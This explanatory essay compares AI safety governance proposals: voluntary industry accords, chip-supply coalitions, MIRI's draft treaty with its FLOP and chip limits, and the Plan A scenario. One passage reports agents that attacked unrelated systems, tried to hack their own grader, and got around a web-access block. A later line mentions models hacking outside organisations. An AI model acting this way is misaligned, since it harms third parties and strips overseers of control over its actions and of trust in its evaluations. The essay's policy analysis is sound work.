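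The Seoul commitments produced a similar result. By 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had counted published safety frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies that had by then signed. Even a company that keeps its promise may not prevent much harm, because each company chooses its own limits. Zhipu, which signed in Seoul, makes the GLM models, including the open-weight model that built working attacks on Firefox.

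Nobody can yet assess compliance with the White House Accord, whose first deadlines fall at the end of 2026. Its effect could be small even if every company complies, because the companies already take some of the steps in some form or had previously promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A norm reduces danger only where it changes what people do, so 38% coverage may bring much less than 38% of the possible benefit.

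A company can also follow a norm sincerely and still leave some of its own work uncovered. OpenAI already had safeguards before the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which a large group of its agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. One of the targets was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei, who runs a rival company, describes the agents as behaving like a devoted collective and sacrificing themselves for the group's success.

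Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that a model got around the mechanism OpenAI had built to keep it off the web. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable but similarly misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is his own forecast, but the incident showed that a leading developer can lose control of a model before releasing it.

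A norm that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover such an incident. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and devoted roughly half of its compute to research and training. If its controls covered 90% of that half, the remaining 87,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, more than half of what xAI used to train Grok 4. The 90% is hypothetical, but METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had not been monitoring some of its training runs. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models.

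Outside checks like METR's are the strongest part of the accord, because a company may not know where its own controls fail. They help only if the auditor can see the whole company. An auditor who examines only a company's public models could approve all of them without learning of an unmonitored training run.

### Whether self-regulation has any force

Critics of the accord ask who will make the companies comply. The French lawyer Eric Barbry told AFP that nobody can punish a company that breaks its promises, and that an audit will not stop incidents. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that companies can still decide how much oversight they face. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had in effect agreed to grade each other's homework.

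Karpf makes the most detailed criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that threat, he expects evaluators to become dependent on the companies they watch, and eventually to apply for jobs there if the companies' staff earn several times as much as they do. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

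Supporters have several replies. One, from Sacks, is to rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, instead of government approval of models in advance. Liability gives even a company that has signed no agreement a reason to be careful. It works much less well for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth and a court can act only after the damage. A developer that might cause a catastrophe therefore has too little reason to prevent it.

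Public promises can also have some force without a law. Barbry himself thinks companies cannot simply ignore a voluntary code while calls for regulation are growing. After two months, the White House went back to the six companies and obtained dates that it could publicly hold them to. Companies also sometimes act against their commercial interests without being legally required to, as OpenAI did the day before the accord when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

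But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The accord's second and fourth layers might have helped by giving an internal team a route to an independent board committee. However, the accord does not require the committee to delay a valuable product, and it is unclear whether the committee would.

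Karpf's objection is strongest against norms that require large sacrifices from companies. Testing a model costs much less than training it, and the results help the company sell it. Pacing can make a company lose its lead, so a promise to slow down is much harder to keep without a law or binding agreement. Amodei largely accepts this. He wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and he says some forms of coordination on pacing are legally difficult without government support.

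### What happens when followers catch up

The other main objection is that the leaders' advantage does not last. On Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, the best open-weight model is only six or seven months behind the best closed ones. If Amodei is right that leading models could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months of September 2026, and the gap stays the same, a model with that ability would first become available for anyone to download sometime between about September 2027 and April 2028.

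Defenders of the view reply that a few months can be enough if people use them well. Amodei expects the leaders' systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. A leading developer could use its newest model to find software flaws and help repair them before weaker models can exploit them. Such work follows the best-shot rule, so one careful leader could protect many people. Amodei also thinks that even one or two extra years of alignment work before models reach critical capability levels would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

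This reply is more convincing for some dangers than for others. Programmers can fix many software flaws in days, although users may take much longer to install the fixes. Developing vaccines and other defences against a new pathogen may take far longer than the leaders' advantage lasts. Safety methods that leaders publish can also reach followers in time, but they help only if followers choose to use them.

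### Which harms it handles well

A safety norm that covers only a few leading developers works best against those developers' own accidents. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident began inside one company, and better controls there could have prevented it regardless of what the rest of the industry did.

It also works fairly well against the misuse of capabilities that only the leaders' models have. If only three companies offer models that can find a certain kind of software flaw, all three must refuse to help attackers, because an attacker will try each in turn. The weakest-link rule still applies, but only to three companies. The protection ends once someone publishes an open-weight model with the same capability.

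For loss of control, whether covering the leading developers is enough depends on which developer makes the first serious mistake. While only the leaders have systems that could cause great damage, they are the most likely to make it, and covering them removes most of the danger. Later, a less careful follower could make the same mistake with the kind of system the leaders have learned to handle safely.

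## The view that the countries controlling chip supply are enough

A careless follower can repeat a leader's mistake only if it can get enough chips, so some people want a safety norm to bind the countries that control the supply of advanced chips. If those countries comply and sell chips only to others that comply, developers elsewhere will lack the hardware to train a dangerous system, whatever they think of the norm.

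The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the properties that make compute suitable for enforcing a safety norm. Frontier training needs a great deal of compute, large sites are hard to hide, and governments can withhold chips more easily than algorithms. Chips are also a source of conflict because countries can withhold them, and some already restrict exports.

### MIRI's case for partial adoption

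The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to halt work on artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until someone can build it safely. Its Technical Governance Team has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track chips to check compliance. The team also wrote an essay answering the common objection that cautious countries would stop while reckless ones carried on and overtook them.

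MIRI concedes that a single reckless project outside the coalition could cancel out the restraint of every member, and that a pause cannot remove the risk entirely until the whole world joins. It hopes for at least as much participation as in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost every country has joined. It claims that members of a smaller coalition could make outside projects slow, visible and easy to disrupt while they recruit the remaining countries.

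Members would first stop supplying non-parties with AI chips and the specialised equipment for making them. MIRI expects that non-parties would then be unable to finish a frontier training run in a reasonable time or run existing high-end models at a competitive cost.

Members would also gather their own chips into monitored sites, which the draft calls Covered Chip Clusters, and verify how each site uses them. This would show members that none of them is cheating and prevent non-members from using the chips remotely. Without such a limit, a country that cannot buy chips can rent them, as Chinese companies generally may under current US export rules.

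Coalition members would also make it illegal for their citizens and organisations to fund, host, teach, publish or equip banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved to a country outside the coalition to continue this work would risk arrest. To enforce these rules, the coalition would interview researchers, place auditors in selected organisations, and offer whistleblowers protection and asylum.

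Countries that joined could use the coalition's clusters for beneficial applications, and poorer members would receive technical help. The founding members would do much of the early monitoring, when there are many non-members to watch and few members to share the cost. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services, restrictions on raw materials, and possibly sanctions and visa bans. The import bans would also protect members' companies from foreign rivals that save money by skipping safety work.

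If a project still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling the hardware. In extreme cases it would destroy the project. It would apply the same measures to members that cheat and countries that leave. A departing member would have 12 months to help neutralise its chip clusters, so that it could not use membership to stockpile chips and then withdraw.

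### The smallest coalition that could work

A finished AI chip needs a design, an advanced processor, high-bandwidth memory and packaging. Withholding any one of these stops production, so in principle a single country with a monopoly on one of them could block every outsider. Additional members guard against one supplier defecting or an outsider learning to replace a missing part. The table gives the main consequence of leaving out each of six countries while the other five take part.

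| Country | What it contributes | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most chip designs, most leading developers and about 72% of AI compute | The norm misses most frontier development |
| Taiwan | TSMC's factories and packaging | Outsiders can order advanced processors, though they still need memory |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Huawei can buy the part it lacks most |
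| Netherlands | All extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Outsiders can equip new factories over several years |
| Japan | Silicon wafers, chemicals and factory equipment | Outsiders can build and supply factories more easily |
| China | A separate chip industry and about 10% of AI compute | The largest outsider can make its own chips |

Some countries' absence from the coalition would matter much sooner than others'. South Korea's absence would matter within months, because memory is already the main limit on Huawei's output. The absence of the Netherlands or Japan would take longer to matter, because a lithography machine is useless without a factory and the engineers to run it. If China were a member, the coalition could probably manage for some years without the Netherlands or Japan, because no country left outside it is close to making advanced chips.

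These six countries control nearly all new supply, but not all the chips that already exist. Countries other than the United States and China have received 18% of AI compute since 2022. If they held the same share of the stock at the end of 2025, they had about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. American companies own many of these chips, and the other four suppliers host some. But a country with a tenth of that amount could exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest proposed treaty ceiling, in a hundred days.

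MIRI therefore thinks it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips also join, even if they make none. The smallest coalition that could enforce such a ceiling is then the main suppliers plus any country that hosts a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents. There may be few such countries. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. South Korea is an essential supplier but has no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

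### What fails without China

China already has enough compute to break most proposed limits. Its companies had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 if Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is right. At 40% utilisation, these could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a hundred days, six times the highest proposed limit. Nobody could put them all into one run, but a sixth of them would nearly reach that limit.

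Denying China foreign parts would slow the growth of its AI compute but not stop it. Even if a lack of foreign memory held Huawei to 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output, Huawei would still produce the equivalent of 230,000 H100s a year. On paper, those chips could complete a training run larger than Grok 4's in a hundred days. Huawei's weaker software would lengthen the run, but a second year's production would more than make up for that.

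In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a coalition that would probably exclude China. His Secure Chips Agreement needs the active participation of only five allies: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It copies a provision of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that bars members from exporting nuclear material to countries without approved safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found to be regulating frontier AI properly.

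The agreement would grow out of existing export controls. Chipmakers and the largest buyers would first record every transfer in a registry, and auditors would check samples of it. Later chips would carry security features, including one that measures how long a chip takes to respond to a coded message, because a chip moved to another continent responds slightly too late. The allies would make access to chips conditional on the agency's approval only after these steps.

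Belfield thinks the supply chain makes AI chips easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. He also expects members to refuse to supply chips to a "compute haven", a country whose weak rules attract developers as a tax haven's low taxes attract money.

Belfield and MIRI disagree about China partly because they want different norms. Belfield wants frontier developers to assess and test their models, and he assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on more compute. If the worst dangers always appear first at the frontier, a coalition can make the newest systems safer while China remains a generation behind. MIRI wants to prevent anyone from reaching a particular level of capability. An indefinite halt would therefore have to include China, because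 it would fail even if China reached that level five years late.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed AI scenarios, takes a middle position. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, he says the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. This makes it less dangerous than it looks for the United States to act alone temporarily, but Chinese developers would presumably still catch up if the leading American models stopped improving.

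Phillips-Robins and colleagues, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also want a coalition without China, but their Compute Coalition is a plan for democracies to lead in AI infrastructure, not a safety rule that everyone must follow. They want democracies to build data centres faster and cooperate across the supply chain. The plan also includes joint safety research and common standards for reporting incidents. They argue that democratic leadership would make AI safer because authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures. This is a reason for democracies to be ahead, but it gives China no reason to slow down.

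Their financial model still helps in judging a chip coalition, because it shows how much a data-centre owner could gain by avoiding slow rules. A one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life. The United Arab Emirates can complete such a project in about 22 months, slightly faster than the United States and nearly twice as fast as Germany. If a safety norm delayed construction in member countries, companies would have a strong reason to build in the Gulf instead. The coalition could remove that advantage by refusing to send chips to Gulf countries that didn't follow the norm.

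### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes an agreement in which only the United States and China are indispensable. The scenario, called Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction, delays superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed to it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing chips, and move almost all of them to data centres that each side can audit. Both then raise a common limit on AI capabilities at the same rate.

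The agreement is designed on the assumption that each side will cheat if it can. The scenario estimates that 98.5% of existing chips would be located, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about secret projects. Either government would eventually be able to stop the chips in monitored data centres at any time. If the agreement collapsed, the two sides would destroy the data centres built under it, so that a renewed race would not start with far more compute than before.

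Alexander says that including countries other than the United States and China "isn't strictly necessary", because none of them can do much with AI. He describes those that host important chip factories as client states on "very short leashes". Taiwan is by far the most important of these. A plan that relies on Taiwan obeying both Washington and Beijing has a serious weakness, because the two disagree about who should govern it.

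*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) also casts doubt on the claim that other countries can do little, arguing that a partnership of mid-sized economies could produce frontier models. If so, the two great powers need those countries' consent, or at least have to keep chips away from them.

Plan A would create a need for more members over time. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that middle powers would receive a share of compute for joining. By 2035 in the scenario, about ten companies in three to six countries have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. Any of those countries could break the limit if it left. Kokotajlo therefore wants the agreement to grow until it includes every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain.

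Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the harder problem is getting the first two members to agree. Plan A offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved the American lead as another form of export control. Alexander sees the same facts as a reason for optimism about China, which is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. This answers Friedman's objection about China, but American agreement still depends on whether leaders in Washington come to fear an uncontrolled race more than they value winning it. The scenario's writers put the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%.

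### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI safety, but neither has accepted a limit on compute. China's commerce ministry reported a first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, but their summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026). The White House and the Chinese State Council then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, in statements that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes.

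The press compared the channel to a nuclear hotline. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side would use it to alert the other to serious incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

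As of mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) had found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. In September, the Chinese commentator 王智远 (2026) had identified a related dispute in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* over which side decides that an incident is serious enough to report. If a country alone decides when to report, it can stay silent about its most embarrassing failures.

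Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

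A warning channel can reduce the damage from an accident or prevent one side from mistaking it for an attack, but it does not bring any chips under a common rule. Before the September summit, the US trade representative said chip export controls were not on the agenda, and Washington tightened limits on advanced chip sales to China shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. The United States therefore still uses its control of chips mainly against the country that MIRI's coalition most needs as a partner.

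### Old chips, new factories and researchers who leave

Withholding new chips leaves non-parties with the chips they already own. MIRI replies that chips wear out and become obsolete, and Belfield adds that companies must keep buying new generations to compete at the frontier. But obsolescence helps the coalition only while the frontier is advancing. During a halt, a non-party can work towards a fixed level of capability at its own pace. If it started with 500,000 H100-equivalents and lost a tenth of its remaining chips each year, it would have about 295,000 after five years, still just enough to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in a hundred days. MIRI's better reply is to bring the large chip owners into the coalition at the start. It thinks most of them depend so much on trade with the United States or China that economic pressure would persuade them to join.

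Denying countries chips also gives them a reason to smuggle chips and build their own factories. Belfield answered in 2024 that export controls already created these incentives, that smuggling was small, and that independent production was years or decades away. Export controls still create these incentives, but smuggling now looks more important. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips provide more than a third of Chinese companies' total compute. Huawei has increased its chip production but still depends on foreign memory.

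MIRI has an easier answer because its coalition includes China, the only country with a nearly complete chip industry outside the allied supply chain. MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone outside the coalition to make state-of-the-art chips. The coalition would have to keep China satisfied with the agreement, but it would not have to stay ahead of China technologically, as a coalition of allies alone would.

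Researchers can move more easily than factories. MIRI acknowledges that even a few experts could greatly strengthen a project in a country outside the agreement, because so few people can advance frontier AI. To address this, it proposes the ban on assistance, travel restrictions for people with sensitive knowledge, and paid positions in safer research. Paid positions are probably the easiest for a democracy to defend. Arresting someone for teaching abroad would be much harder to justify, and a country outside the agreement that wanted the researcher would have little reason to cooperate.

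Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to knowledge. Companies would have to publish their research, though not their models' weights, so that outsiders could check it and rivals could catch up. A researcher who moved abroad would then take fewer secrets, but anyone outside the agreement could read the papers, so the agreement would depend even more on controlling chips. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that someone might publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another thought this unlikely because about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute. Kokotajlo replied that restricting publication would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but said he was open to it with enough political support.

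The threat of force may be the most dangerous part of MIRI's plan. A country that expects an attack on its data centres has reason to hide them, defend them or finish its project quickly. MIRI recognises that other countries might also abandon the agreement and start racing if they doubted that the coalition could stop the project. It proposes to escalate gradually and limit the damage, using sanctions and inspections to give a government several chances to back down before anyone touches its hardware. MIRI also considers uncontrolled superintelligence more dangerous than nuclear war, so it accepts risks that would be unreasonable if the danger were smaller.

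MIRI cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran as precedents, but neither is very reassuring. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. Other countries repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and in 2026 Iran was at war with the United States. The nuclear treaty can survive one country like North Korea because a country with the bomb may never use it. MIRI's agreement might not survive a similar failure, because MIRI regards a single misaligned superintelligence as a threat to everyone, even if its builders mean no harm.

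## The view that almost no compute can be left out

Some people think a safety norm must cover almost all of the world's compute because they believe a single misaligned superintelligence would threaten everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), both of MIRI, give the starkest version of this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with methods at all like today's, however good their intentions, all humans will die, including those in countries that had banned the technology.

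MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, follows the same reasoning. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Nobody knows how much longer it would then take to reach superintelligence.

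### The premises

This is Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule applied to AI, and it depends on five separate claims:

1. A sufficiently capable AI system could do irreversible harm to the whole world.
2. A developer that builds such a system with present methods will probably lose control of it.
3. Some developer outside the norm will have enough compute and knowledge to build one.
4. At least one such developer will go ahead.
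5. Nobody will be able to stop the system once it is running, even with powerful AI systems of their own.

Few experts dismiss the first claim. In 2023 hundreds of prominent figures signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The fourth claim is also hard to deny, because even some people who fear superintelligence are trying to build it. Elon Musk has suggested that he joined the race because it would continue without him.

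The second claim is much more controversial. MIRI says many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, far below what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. MIRI argues that even 10% is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

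People also dispute the third and fifth claims. The third depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs, and the fifth on whether defenders could contain it. MIRI expects superintelligence to produce at least one new weapon or technique that is catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) gives a more general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but it cannot uninvent a technology.

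Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

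Bostrom's best-known example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, that would be about 8,000 people. A misaligned superintelligence is closer to another of his cases, a technology whose hidden danger ruins people who meant no harm. A norm against that kind of technology has to bind well-meaning developers as well as malicious ones.

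Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. He also sets the bar for devastation below extinction, so a disaster that killed 15% of the world's people would count, even though civilisation might recover from it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning developers can cause a disaster because they judge the risks differently. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which each person can take an action that would affect everyone, and will take it if they think it would do more good than harm. Whoever has the most optimistic estimate then decides for the whole group. In a larger group, the most optimistic estimate is likely to be further above the truth, so a harmful action becomes more likely.

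For example, suppose building a certain system would do one unit of net harm, and each developer's estimate contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. A lone developer would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With five developers, at least one would go ahead 58% of the time, and with ten, 82%.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should share their reasoning, treat others' restraint as evidence, and be willing to follow the group's judgement over their own. A treaty can go further by taking the decision away from the individual developer. Under MIRI's agreement, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any large training run. The more cautious of the two would therefore decide, and some harmless runs would not go ahead.

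The curse also applies to enforcement. MIRI's agreement would allow members to attack a project as a last resort. If several governments each judged the evidence for themselves, the most alarmed might attack a harmless project. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council in charge of the agreement would review whether an attack had been necessary and proportionate, but by then it would be too late to prevent the mistake.

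### The chance that at least one developer fails

Suppose n developers each have a chance p of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and their failures are independent. The chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives:

**chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If p is 5%, the chance of catastrophe is about 23% with five developers and 40% with ten.

This calculation supports wide coverage, but it does not show that partial coverage is useless. If a norm stopped nine of the ten developers from building the system, the risk of a catastrophe would fall from 40% to 5%, though a catastrophe would still harm people who had been careful.

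Partial coverage achieves little when each remaining developer is very likely to fail. If each developer had a 90% chance of failing, stopping nine out of ten would reduce the risk only from almost 100% to 90%. Yudkowsky and Soares want a norm that covers everyone because they think anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods is very likely to fail. Someone who puts the chance of failure at 5% could accept their other premises and still see great value in a norm that covered most developers.

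The developers that stay outside a norm are probably less careful than average, which makes partial coverage less effective. If nine developers each have a 3% chance of failure and the tenth has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one fails is about 39%. Stopping the nine careful ones removes only about half of that risk.

Failures are also unlikely to be fully independent. Developers train their models in similar ways and read the same research, so their safety methods may share flaws. The table holds each developer's risk at 5% and varies how much those risks depend on a shared cause.

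| How the risks are related | One developer | Five developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 50% chance that the safety problem is hard; each developer then has a 10% risk, and otherwise none | 5% | 20% | 33% |
| 10% chance that the safety problem is very hard; each developer then has a 50% risk, and otherwise none | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| All fail together or none do | 5% | 5% | 5% |

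Correlation makes a catastrophe less likely for a given p, but it also reduces the benefit of stopping most developers. When the risks are independent, stopping nine out of ten developers removes seven-eighths of the danger. It removes half in the third case and none in the last, because there the one remaining developer would fail whenever the others would have.

The risk also adds up over time. A single uncovered developer with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about an 18% chance of doing so within 20 years. This matters for MIRI's plan because MIRI thinks the halt may have to last for decades.

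### The limits in MIRI's agreement

MIRI's agreement, published in November 2025, limits the size of training runs and the number of chips people can keep outside monitored sites. MIRI left the limits unchanged in its 2026 summary.

| Limit | What it applies to | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Any training run | The developer must report the run in advance, and inspectors must approve it |
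| 10²³ FLOP | Further training of an existing model | Banned |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Any training run | Banned |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Chips in one place or linked together | The owner must keep them in a monitored site |

A developer training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only training methods from an approved list. The agreement's technical body could request copies of the model during training and pause the run if it saw worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

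The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. MIRI accepts that nobody can stop people from using those models, but it wants to stop anyone from making them much more capable through further training.

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is low by current standards. A training run of that size would cost around a million dollars and use about a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Grok 4 used about 500 times the ceiling. Existing laws have much higher thresholds and do not ban training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

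Sixteen H100s are less than a millionth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation and a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI estimates two years because it assumes 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed. On MIRI's assumptions, the 16 chips would reach the monitored range in about a week.

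MIRI's position is that almost no *concentrated* compute can stay outside the norm, because the limit applies to each cluster rather than to the world's total. Someone could divide 1% of the world's chips into 12,500 clusters of 16, each small enough to stay outside a monitored site. About 18 of these clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. The agreement therefore treats separate clusters as one if they work together or share a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, and it restricts research on distributed training.

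### Whether 16 chips is too few

A reader of MIRI's online announcement objected that the limit is far too low. The reader argued that the largest known training runs had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match them. The reader suggested a limit of about 64 H100s, which would keep a small cluster about 50 years from the frontier even after a tenfold improvement in methods.

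MIRI replied that most of the difference comes from the ceiling on training runs. MIRI wants to keep small clusters from reaching a level 500 times lower than the 2025 frontier, which was the reader's limit. On MIRI's assumptions, 64 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months, which is far too soon for a rule meant to make secret runs impractical. The reader's allowance for better methods also looks small, because a tenfold gain takes roughly two years if methods keep improving about threefold a year, the historical rate that MIRI cites.

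MIRI agrees that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* nevertheless gives several reasons for setting the ceiling well below them:

- Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence or an AI that can do AI research by itself.
- Developers can measure a model's abilities only after training it, when it may be too late to contain.
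- The agreement might not take effect for a year or two, and better methods would by then make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable.
- Frontier models already seemed close to some dangerous abilities, such as helping novices to make biological weapons.

The last reason looks stronger now than when MIRI gave it, because several leading developers have admitted that their models hacked outside organisations during tests. But MIRI calls its ceiling a gamble, because even 10²⁴ FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence.

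Yudkowsky and Soares would set the chip limit lower still, at about eight H100s. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, part of their book's online supplement, they argue that setting the limit too high would kill everyone, whereas setting it too low would only hamper a few people's projects. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few individuals. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also in the supplement, sets the limit at 16 and describes this as probably safe for some time.

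This argument is too strong by itself, because it would justify halving any limit, however low. MIRI stops at 16 H100s because very few individuals own that many and smaller clusters are harder to find. It admits that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor even clusters of 16, although it would let the agreement's technical body lower the limit to eight if necessary.

Another reader, unlike the first, thought 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough to build a superintelligence. One H100 could do that much computation in a little over a day. If this is right, no limit on chips could work, and a treaty would have to rely on something else.

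### What such strict limits would cost

The most obvious drawback is that people would go without the medical, scientific and economic benefits of more capable general models, though they could keep using existing ones. MIRI concedes that too low a ceiling would waste a huge amount of value, and that its plan would hurt industry and financial markets. The agreement would also restrict research into faster AI chips and new ways of making them, so the losses would extend well beyond the companies that train models.

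Some ordinary businesses might also come under the rules. The draft's definition of AI chips can include hardware bought for other purposes that could be used for AI. MIRI says an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 H100s are equivalent to 48 to 160 PCs. A film studio's rendering room or a large gaming café might therefore exceed the limit, unless negotiators defined AI chips more narrowly.

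Monitoring worries critics more. MIRI often compares its agreement to nuclear treaties, but uranium has only two main uses, weapons and electricity, and inspectors can control it without knowing what anyone does with the electricity. AI chips have many more uses, and critics argue that nobody has found a way to detect the dangerous ones without invading everyone else's privacy.

A critic of the AI Futures Project raises a similar objection to Plan A in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* The plan would give governments physical access to the data centres that run AI, making it technically easy for them to read what people ask their AI systems. If most business and politics came to depend on those systems, a government could watch almost everything. One of the plan's defenders replies that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, and that only a long halt could plausibly be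 safer in this respect.

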